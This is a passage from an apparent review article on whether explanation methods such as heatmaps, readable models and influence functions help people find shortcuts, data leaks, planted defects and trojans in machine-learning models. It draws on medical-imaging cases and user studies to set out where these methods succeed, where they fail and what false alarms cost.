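The asthma graph showed a problem that the 1990s rule had already exposed, but the lower risks for patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease were new findings. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody knew, because the rule-based system had no rule about it. Using a readable model to check an unreadable one trained on the same data can therefore reveal some defects and miss others.

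The graphs also revealed how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and further inspection showed that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Apparently, the rate was recorded as 0 if it was normal or had not been measured, as it was for 91% of patients. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would receive a value absent from its training data. As with the asthma pattern, measuring accuracy on test patients from the same records would not reveal this problem.

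### Chest X-rays and the order of discovery

In two prominent cases of shortcuts in medical imaging, the first evidence came from testing models at other hospitals, although explanations often get credit for exposing such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A model that ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

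The researchers tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by building training sets that differed only in those rates. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. So the network was using where an image came from to predict pneumonia.

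Their best-known heatmap highlights a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The heatmap comes from a separate network that they trained to identify the hospital, which it did almost perfectly. It therefore shows a clue that the pneumonia network could have used, but not that the network did use it. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports a similar problem in later models, which still used differences between data sources after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

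In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models using a common design in which all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the others from another. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Simpler models and a different way of labelling the images did not close the gap. Heatmaps highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a pair of networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often altered the markers too.

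DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by altering the images. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Outside testing had revealed the defect, explanations had suggested causes, and these alterations confirmed two of them.

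The order was different in other well-known cases:

| Case | Origin of the defect | What first revealed it | Role of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse source tag | Accidental | A heatmap | Found it |
| Aeroplane padding | Accidental | SpRAy | Found it |
| Asthma and pneumonia | Accidental | A readable rule | Found it |
| Chest pain and pneumonia | Accidental | A readable graph | Raised a suspicion |
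| Pneumonia X-rays | Accidental | Tests at other hospitals | Showed a possible clue |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Accidental | Tests on outside images | Suggested causes |
| Huskies and snow | Planted | Already known | Demonstrated the method |
| Children returning to hospital | Planted | Already known | Demonstrated the method |
| Mislabelled emails | Planted | Already known | Demonstrated the method |

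The accidental cases show that explanations can reveal defects that experts had missed. But researchers chose to publish these successes, so the cases don't show how often the same methods find nothing. Measuring that requires controlled tests with many planted defects.

Explanations may reveal shortcuts that testing at outside hospitals misses, since a model that uses a shortcut found at every hospital will pass. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses the chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. Such a model could do well at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A heatmap centred on the drain would at least give a radiologist a reason to question the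 model's prediction.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that it will not have when it makes real predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of an incident such as unjustified use of force. Investigators may take a long time to decide whether an incident was unjustified. If the training data include the final status of each case, the model can learn from a decision that would not yet have been made when it makes a real prediction. An explanation that ranked "case status" as highly important could alert a developer or a police expert to the leak.

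Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome a model was supposed to predict. The correlation also held in the validation data, so the model's accuracy would look excellent. If an explanation listed the ID number as the top reason for a prediction, the problem would be hard to overlook. This example is an argument about what an explanation would reveal, not a report of a leak that somebody found this way.

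Permutation importance is a simple way to rank features for a whole model. Du and colleagues explain that a developer shuffles one feature across the test set, measures how far accuracy falls, and repeats this for every feature. Shuffling a leaked feature should cause a large fall. But if two columns contain the same leaked information, shuffling one may make little difference, because the model can still use the other.

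The feature also needs a recognisable name. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", which a police officer can judge, with "positive first principal component of arrest data", which combines many columns into one number. A leak inside that second feature would probably go unnoticed. Some leaks involve no suspicious feature. If a developer splits the records at random instead of by date, the model may train on events from after the period it is tested on, and the developer would have to check how the data were split to find the mistake.

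## Which explanation methods detect defects planted on purpose?

Experimenters plant defects to measure how often explanation methods miss them. They train one model on sound data and another on data they have tampered with, apply the same explanation method to both, and compare the results. If the explanations look the same, the method can't be used to tell the two models apart, and if both point to the planted defect, the method will also raise false alarms about sound models.

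The best-known experiments with deliberately planted defects date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used the image classifiers of the time. Their results describe that period, and newer tools may do better.

### Four planted defects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested fifteen feature attribution methods. They sorted defects by whether they enter the system through the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs it receives in use, and then planted four defects.

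The researchers planted a spurious cue by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the shortcut. They then compared each explanation method's heatmaps with an ideal map that puts all the weight on the background. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient reference, which allowed for how each method scores an empty background, all fifteen scored at least 0.78.

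**Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For mislabelled photos, they compared this model's heatmaps with those from a model trained on the same photos with correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps gave little sign of the error. This is probably because a heatmap of a dog photo highlights the dog whether the network classifies it as a dog or a bird. Koh and Liang's spam experiment suggests that influence functions suit this defect better.

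**Overwritten parameters.** The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and replaced its weights with random values one layer at a time, starting at the top. The upper layers turn visual features into a decision, so a faithful heatmap should change as soon as they are random. The heatmaps from six methods barely changed: Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, Deep Taylor, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one variant of LRP. These methods modify the backward pass in a way that favours positive contributions, so their heatmaps depend mainly on the lower layers and can look sharp and sensible even when the network's decisions are random. This casts some doubt on LRP heatmaps in general, but less on the horse tag finding, which Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by cutting and pasting the tag.

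**Unfamiliar inputs.** The researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. With the plain gradient method, the digit network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.70 to those of a network trained on clothing, but the two networks' pixel rankings were essentially uncorrelated (0.001). A person comparing the heatmaps by eye could easily miss a difference that a program would find by comparing the rankings.

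In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), one reviewer calls the paper's three categories of defects "neither sound nor complete". The categories leave out defects from pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large unlabelled dataset, and it is unclear whether adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) belong under data or model.

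The reviewer is right about the categories, and the omission of pretraining matters more now that most large models depend on it. But the four results don't depend on the categories, since each concerns one specific defect. A more serious problem is that a defect's category doesn't predict which methods will detect it. The spurious background and the wrong labels are both data defects, yet the same fifteen methods detected the first fairly well and the second badly, so a developer can't assume that a method that catches one data defect will catch another.

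Another reviewer objected that the researchers applied the methods the same way to every defect. The reviewer argued that to find out why a model misclassifies an example, one should explain the model's loss on that example instead of its output. The poor result on wrong labels may therefore be partly due to how the researchers used the methods.

### Predictions or attributions?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photos, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

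| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The figures are median ratings. Participants also firmly rejected the model with a randomised top layer and the model that received unfamiliar breeds. For these two models and the one with wrong labels, most participants cited wrong predictions as their reason, and few mentioned the heatmaps. The paper concludes that people rely mainly on predictions.

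That conclusion fits three of the four defects, which all made the predictions visibly wrong. People can reject a model that calls a beagle a poodle without seeing a heatmap. For the fourth defect, the spurious background, the heatmaps do seem to have raised doubts. Most participants cited them, saying that they had not highlighted the expected part of the image, and with two of the three methods, participants rated the model lower than the sound one. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model.

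Two features of the design make the result hard to interpret. A reviewer pointed out that participants could choose only one reason, so anyone who noticed both a wrong prediction and an odd heatmap had to leave one out. Every participant also saw heatmaps, so no comparison group decided from the predictions alone.

### Spurious correlations that nobody suspects

In the background test, the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a more realistic situation, in which an engineer receives a defective model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They planted three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class, such as the hands of children who had not reached puberty.

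They checked that each model had learned its signal by adding the signal to images from other classes. A model counted as defective if this switched its answer to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every such rate was below 10%. The following table gives the similarity scores for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
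|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective against sound model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Defective against sound model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

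In the first row, all four methods highlight the tag when the model uses it, which matches the encouraging result from 2020. But the second row shows that they also highlight the tag, only somewhat less, when the model ignores it. In the dog photos, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on it. The 2020 background test could not reveal this because it compared the heatmaps with ideal maps, not with a sound model's heatmaps of the same pictures.

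The last row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no warning in this case. The scores clearly support this for Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly differ between the two models. The other three methods score below 0.4, which the paper describes as weak similarity, so the defect did seem to change their heatmaps. But the engineer has no version of the model without the defect to compare with, and a heatmap of an untagged image cannot point to the tag. It would also help to know how much heatmaps differ between two sound models.

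In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses. They proposed a score for comparing all types of explanation, and argued that some types may detect unknown spurious correlations after all.

Two other kinds of explanation had different weaknesses. TCAV, a test that uses concept activation vectors, revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it was less prone to false alarms. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, TCAV gave similar results for the defective and sound models. For all three planted signals, influence functions ranked more images with the signal among the most influential training examples when the model was defective. However, the engineer has to start from a test image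 that contains the signal and recognise what the top-ranked images have in common.

Most of the methods failed to detect the background blur. The blur has no edges or obvious location, so even a heatmap that correctly highlighted it would not seem to point to anything specific.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

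| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the defective model. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to the neutral 3, but a neutral tester will not stop a faulty model from going on sale. The influence rankings also lowered the rating of the sound model, so they seem to have made people less sure in general.

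### The cost of false alarms

Defective models may be a small minority of those a team checks, and then even a modest false-alarm rate swamps the real discoveries. Suppose that 10 models in 100 are defective, and that an explanation method leads people to flag 80% of the defective models and 30% of the sound ones. They will flag 8 of the 10 defective models and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of the 35 flagged models, or 23%, are defective. In general, if p is the proportion of defective models, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the proportion of flagged models that are defective is

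p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

| Defective models in 100 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged | Defective among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 30% | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 37 | 10 (27%) |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 17 | 8 (47%) |
| 50 | 80% | 30% | 55 | 40 (73%) |

These rates are invented, but the pattern is general. When defects are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the hit rate to 100%. The last row also shows why a method can look better in experiments than in practice. If half the models in an experiment are defective, most alarms will be right, but a team whose models are mostly sound will get a larger share of false alarms from the same method.

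A 23% success rate still has some use. It is more than double the 10% that the team would get by picking models at random, and only 2 of the 65 unflagged models are defective. Whether the alarms are worth having depends on how much effort it takes to check one. A check might be as easy as pasting a tag onto a few hundred images or as hard as collecting X-rays from another hospital.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) measures how often a language model detects flaws planted in other models. Liu and Yang used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to build eight sound models that predict death or disability. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each: a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point. The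 language model, GPT-6 Astra, could send invented patients to each model and read the predictions, but could not see inside. It examined each model three times, and each time had to describe the model and list any problems.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three misses were all on the model with the smallest reversed effect. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on sound models, and its lists were longer on average for sound models (17.3 problems) than for flawed ones (10.0). A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failures described something real but tiny, such as a small step in a model that consists of steps. For 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no trace of the problem in the model.

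The order of the list was much more useful than its length. The planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. On sound models, the first problem passed the program's check in only 6 of 24 runs. A developer who looked only at first problems that passed the check would have caught nearly every planted flaw and investigated a problem in a quarter of the runs on sound models. Some of those six problems may be real flaws that nobody planted.

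The test still favoured the auditor, because the flaws were large and the instructions named the three kinds to look for. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds found all 24 flaws. The experiment doesn't show what a language model would find without being told what kinds of flaw to expect.

### How quickly a defect comes to light

Many experiments show people only examples that contain the defect. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that this leaves out the hardest part of debugging, finding those examples among thousands of normal ones.

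In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, after deleting every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data. The classifier learned to treat "movie" as praise, and its accuracy on test reviews containing the word fell to 47.5%, no better than chance. An attribution method exposes the defect in any review that contains "movie", but fewer than 3.3% of reviews do. Somebody who inspects 20 random reviews has at most a 49% chance of seeing one that contains the word, and would need to inspect about 69 for a 90% chance. Methods that group explanations, such as SpRAy, could shorten the search.

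Idahl and colleagues also criticise the planted defects. Every such experiment uses the planted defect as the correct answer, but researchers had hardly studied how to plant one well. They propose two main requirements. The model must learn the defect, which experimenters can confirm by testing the model on the original data, and the defect must look natural. In an earlier experiment, researchers had inserted the word "text" at random into positive reviews and "video" into negative ones, which produced ungrammatical sentences that a reader would notice without any explanation. Randomised weights also make a poor test of explanations, because they cause a severe drop in the model's accuracy, a drop that ordinary monitoring catches.

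Experiments with people are expensive, so Chen, Johnson and colleagues suggest screening explanation methods on simulated users first (*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, 2022). A simulated user is a second model trained on the same information a participant would see. If it can't learn to spot the defect from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

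In one test, Chen and colleagues used a data defect from an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues. The defect replaces the ages of 10% of high earners in income data with the average, 38, as careless handling of missing values might. The simulated user had to decide whether a model had learned from damaged data. Chen and colleagues also asked 80 people the same question, 20 for each type of information, after 15 practice examples with feedback. SHAP is an attribution method that divides a prediction among the features, and a GAM is a readable additive model of the same general kind as the pneumonia model.

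| Information | Simulated user, 1 data point | Simulated user, 10 data points | Simulated user, 1,000 data points | People, 1,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63% | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| GAM | 65% | 88% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 57% | 67% | 41% |

Results from the simulated users correctly predicted which methods would help people. They also showed that one explanation reveals little about this defect, while a large collection reveals it completely. This supports the point about search, since the choice of method matters little to someone who looks at only one example.

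The best method depends on the task. LIME did poorly at detecting planted defects, but it was the only one of the three methods that helped people predict whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output.

The gap between 100% and 67% shows that people often fail to use available information. Tests with simulated users are therefore more reliable for ruling a method out than for recommending it. Both the simulated users and the human participants learned from labelled examples of the defect they had to find, so neither result applies to defects that nobody suspects.

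### Triggers missing from the test data

A heatmap explains an existing image, so it can't highlight a troublesome feature that never appears in the available images. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that instead generate new images by searching for whatever makes a network give a particular answer.

The researchers planted twelve trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a jaguar-skin texture over the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photo "cicada". The researchers tampered with about one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style and one in 1,500 for each object, and the network's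 accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

An easier first test applied 16 attribution methods to images that already contained a patch. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any information about the network.

They then tested nine image-generating methods on 1,000 people. Each person saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and chose the trigger from eight options. The best methods did better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none helped people identify the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for the visual styles. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

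The best methods thus recovered some information about triggers that the user had never seen, which heatmaps cannot do. But identifying the trigger was easier in the test than it would be in real debugging, because participants knew that a trigger existed and had the correct answer in front of them. A developer would have to look at a strange generated image and think of "fork" unprompted.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

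All these experiments measure whether somebody notices or identifies a defect. EvalXRL, a benchmark that *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* proposed in August 2026, would measure repair instead. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A language-model coding agent would receive a broken agent and one explanation method, use the method as often as it liked within a budget, and submit a repaired agent. The repair score is

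(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_sound − P_broken)

where P is the agent's performance at its task, and the benchmark limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a sound agent earns 100 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the score is 60/80, or 0.75.

The coding agent may be able to fix the problem without any explanation, so the benchmark subtracts the score the agent achieves with no explanation method. If the agent scores 0.75 with a method and 0.65 without one, the method gets credit for only 0.10. Giving the agent a plain description of the defect would indicate how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

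One planted defect is a wrong discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. For example, an agent may have to choose between a 10-point treasure five steps away and a 1-point treasure one step away. With the correct factor of 0.99, their present values are 9.5 and 0.99. With the faulty factor of 0.3, the values are 0.02 and 0.3, so the agent chooses the smaller treasure. Other proposed defects include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a cooling system trained on summer weather but used in winter.

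The proposal predicts that explanations will sometimes do harm by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The scoring would reveal this, because a misled coding agent would do worse than one without explanations. Explanations helped in an earlier test that the proposal cites. Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the position of the player's ship from an agent that played Space Invaders, and counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

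EvalXRL has two weaknesses as a test of explanations. The coding agent can read the source code, where a discount factor of 0.3 is easy to spot, so the explanations may add little. The coding agent is also told from the start that something is broken, and it can score well by retraining the reinforcement learning agent without diagnosing the fault. The benchmark would therefore not test whether explanations help in noticing defects, and it would be only a weak test of whether they help in locating them. The proposal contained no results and listed a pilot as the next step, but no pilot had appeared by early December 2026.

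### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

Planted defects are probably easier to find than natural ones in most respects. Every bird in the 2020 experiment had a sky behind it, whereas only about a fifth of the horse photos carried the source tag. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to discover than real faults. The one flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of its kind.

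Evidence from computer code supports the same conclusion. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to insert bugs into working machine-learning programs. An expert judged 27 of 30 sampled bugs plausible in real code, so planted defects can look natural. A second language model rated the realism of a larger set, and coding agents were least likely to repair the bugs it rated most realistic. The study did not use explanation methods, but the result suggests that tests with crude defects overstate how well any debugging method works.

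Plausible bugs can still be unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues kept a bug only if it crashed the program or clearly worsened its results. The asthma pattern would not have qualified, because it made the model's predictions on test patients more accurate. Selecting bugs for measurable damage excludes the defects that ordinary testing misses, which are the ones people most need explanations to find.

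However, planted defects can be harder to find when they are rare. A trojan's trigger may appear in one image in several thousand, while a natural shortcut must be fairly common for a model to learn it. A method that misses a rare trojan might therefore still have found the source tag. Missing a strong, visible and common defect is stronger evidence against a method, because a natural defect is unlikely to be easier to find.

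## Do people find more defects when they are shown explanations?

To find out whether explanations help, researchers need to compare people who do the same task with and without them. Few studies make that comparison, and those that do give mixed results. People usually like explanations, and sometimes work faster with them or locate a defect they already know exists. There is much less evidence that explanations help people notice a defect they haven't been warned about. In one large set of experiments, seeing how a model worked made people worse at correcting its biggest mistakes.

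### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

People can prefer explanations that don't reliably help them fix bugs. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote the error messages that appear when a Python program crashes. It used two styles, one brief and practical, the other with more guidance on how to reason about the problem. Programmers recruited online tried to repair faulty code using either a rewritten message or the standard one. They thought the rewritten messages were better, but did not reliably fix more bugs, fix them faster or need fewer attempts with them.

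Other tools save time without helping people find more defects. In *I-Rex* (2026), undergraduates on a database course looked for bugs in two problems in SQL, a language for querying databases. Students who used an interactive debugger finished about eight minutes sooner on average than those who didn't, but found no more bugs. The students chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. OntoDebug's questions had a similar effect on students debugging ontologies.

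Neither of these experiments involved a learned model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with decision-making jobs to predict hourly bike rentals with a model's help. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on a reduced dataset. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and gave it some implausible patterns, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. The model was additive and readable, like the later pneumonia model, and every participant could see its graphs. Half could also question a chat assistant based on a language model, and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers.

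Participants later had to pick, from six options, the range of values where the model was badly wrong. They chose correctly about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Their own predictions had an average error of 99 rentals, against 121 for the model on the same cases. The chat assistant made no difference to any of these results, and participants made only modest use of either kind of help.

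Every participant saw the graphs, so the experiment cannot show how much the graphs contributed. Participants knew from the start that the model was imperfect, and they saw the true number of rentals after each of 16 practice predictions, half of which were badly wrong. Most people also know that strong wind discourages cycling. With this knowledge, someone could have found many of the errors without looking at a graph. The results are preliminary and come from a small sample, and Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study.

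*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) has the same gap. It compares two ways of choosing similar examples to show beside a prediction, so that people can judge whether the prediction is right. The new method raised the average rate of correct judgements from 0.65 to 0.70. This helps someone choose between the two methods, but it does not show that either is better than showing no examples.

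### Heatmaps for choosing between models

An older experiment did include people who were shown no explanations. For *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and randomly assigned them to seven conditions. In the main task, participants chose between two image classifiers that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One had been trained on correct labels, and the other on data in which the researchers had filled the "bus or train" category with pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples showing what each model predicted, then answered 15 questions about which model to deploy or which was more likely to be right about a particular image.

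Six of the seven groups also saw heatmaps. Some came from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two common methods. Others were "oracle" maps, which the researchers generated from simple rules to reveal the right answer. For example, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train, and some other object if it had not. Real heatmaps are unlikely to be this informative, so the oracle maps gave a rough upper limit on how much heatmaps could help.

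| Heatmap | Correct answers, maps with the examples only | Correct answers, maps with the questions too |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without heatmaps answered 67.8% of the questions correctly, and none of the six other groups differed significantly from them. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten percentage points. The difference closest to significance was for people who had SmoothGrad maps while answering, who did worse and got only 48.9% correct (p = 0.010, with a significance threshold of 0.0083).

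Participants did not know the rules behind the oracle maps and had to work out what the highlighting meant. One decided that the better model looked for "long horizontal smears". People who had maps while answering tended to interpret each map separately, and few mentioned comparing the new image with similar examples.

The oracle maps did help people describe the models. Five of the 12 people who saw them mentioned that one model responded to cars, compared with one of the six who saw no maps. Only three of the 24 people who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps mentioned it, so there is no sign that real heatmaps helped.

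On a second task, heatmaps seem to have made the descriptions worse. Participants had to predict whether a model would change its answer after the researchers blurred part of an image. The main pattern was simply that blurring did not change the model's answer if it had found no bus or train in the original. Five of the six people without maps noticed this, but only four of the 12 with oracle maps and three of the 24 with real ones did. Some drew more elaborate theories from the maps instead. One thought the main problem was vehicles at an angle of more than 45 degrees.

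### Information overload

Larger experiments support the idea that explanations can distract people from something obvious. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. The simpler of two formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

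The formula overprices apartments that have more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments, then a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price of the invented apartment. Participants who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than those who didn't see it. They also made larger errors on the two-bathroom apartment, whose real price was known. Participants who had no model came closest to that price.

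People who saw the simpler formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake, even though they understood how the model worked. They were the best at guessing what it would predict.

The next three experiments narrowed down the cause:

- The second used prices typical of the whole United States, in case New York prices had confused people, and the result was the same.
- In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who saw the formula now corrected its mistakes as well as the others did.
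- In the fourth, half of the participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. With it, everyone corrected the model more, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who knew the formula would have guessed a high number. But the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

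The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. The researchers, however, could see from the formula that the model put too much weight on bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit this. Although the display distracted users, it also let a developer predict where the model would fail.

Professionals may not benefit from explanations during routine work either. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts reviewing real online purchases made no better decisions with LIME, SHAP or a third attribution method than with the model's score alone. In another experiment, on matching research papers with reviewers, participants with explanations were more confident but made worse decisions. They did better when the display highlighted passages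 that the two documents had in common, although the highlights did not explain the model. These people were making decisions rather than debugging, but analysts must notice that a score is wrong before they can correctly overrule it.

### Finding the flaw in an agent

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports the best-known positive result. In a group of 30 people, the share who could identify a faulty Space Invaders agent rose from 57% to 90% after they saw explanations. Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning and divided them into two groups. Everyone played the game for five minutes, then watched a video of a working agent and a video of one that could not detect its own ship. The researchers told them that one of the agents had faulty sensors and asked which. In the first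 group, 17 of the 30 chose correctly before seeing explanations.

This group then studied 20 explanations, ten for each agent. Each showed a moment from the game beside a slightly altered version in which the agent would have acted differently, with the changes highlighted. For each one, participants said what they thought the agent was paying attention to, and at the end they saw a chart of their answers. Afterward, 27 of the 30 correctly identified the flawed agent. They also had to say whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. The share who diagnosed the flaw correctly rose from zero after the videos to 60% after the explanations.

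People might improve on a second attempt even without explanations, and no group tried again without them. But the other 30 participants provide a partial check, because they followed the same procedure with different pictures. Instead of an altered image, they saw the closest match from 25 million recorded moments in which the agent had acted differently. Their correct choices fell from 19 to 14, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and only 17% diagnosed the flaw. So a second attempt with 20 pictures and a chart was not enough unless the pictures were the right kind.

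The recorded moments often differed from the original in many ways at once, such as an extra alien or a restarted game. The altered images differed from it much less. In the flawed agent's altered images, the ship never moved, which was a strong clue that its position did not affect the agent's choices. Unlike the recorded moments, the altered images were not perfectly realistic, since they were sometimes blurred or missing small objects, but realism mattered less than a clear contrast.

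Participants knew throughout that exactly one of the two agents was faulty. The experiment therefore tested whether they could identify and diagnose the faulty agent, but not whether they would have suspected it if they had seen it alone. It also could not measure how often the images would lead people to suspect an agent that had no fault.

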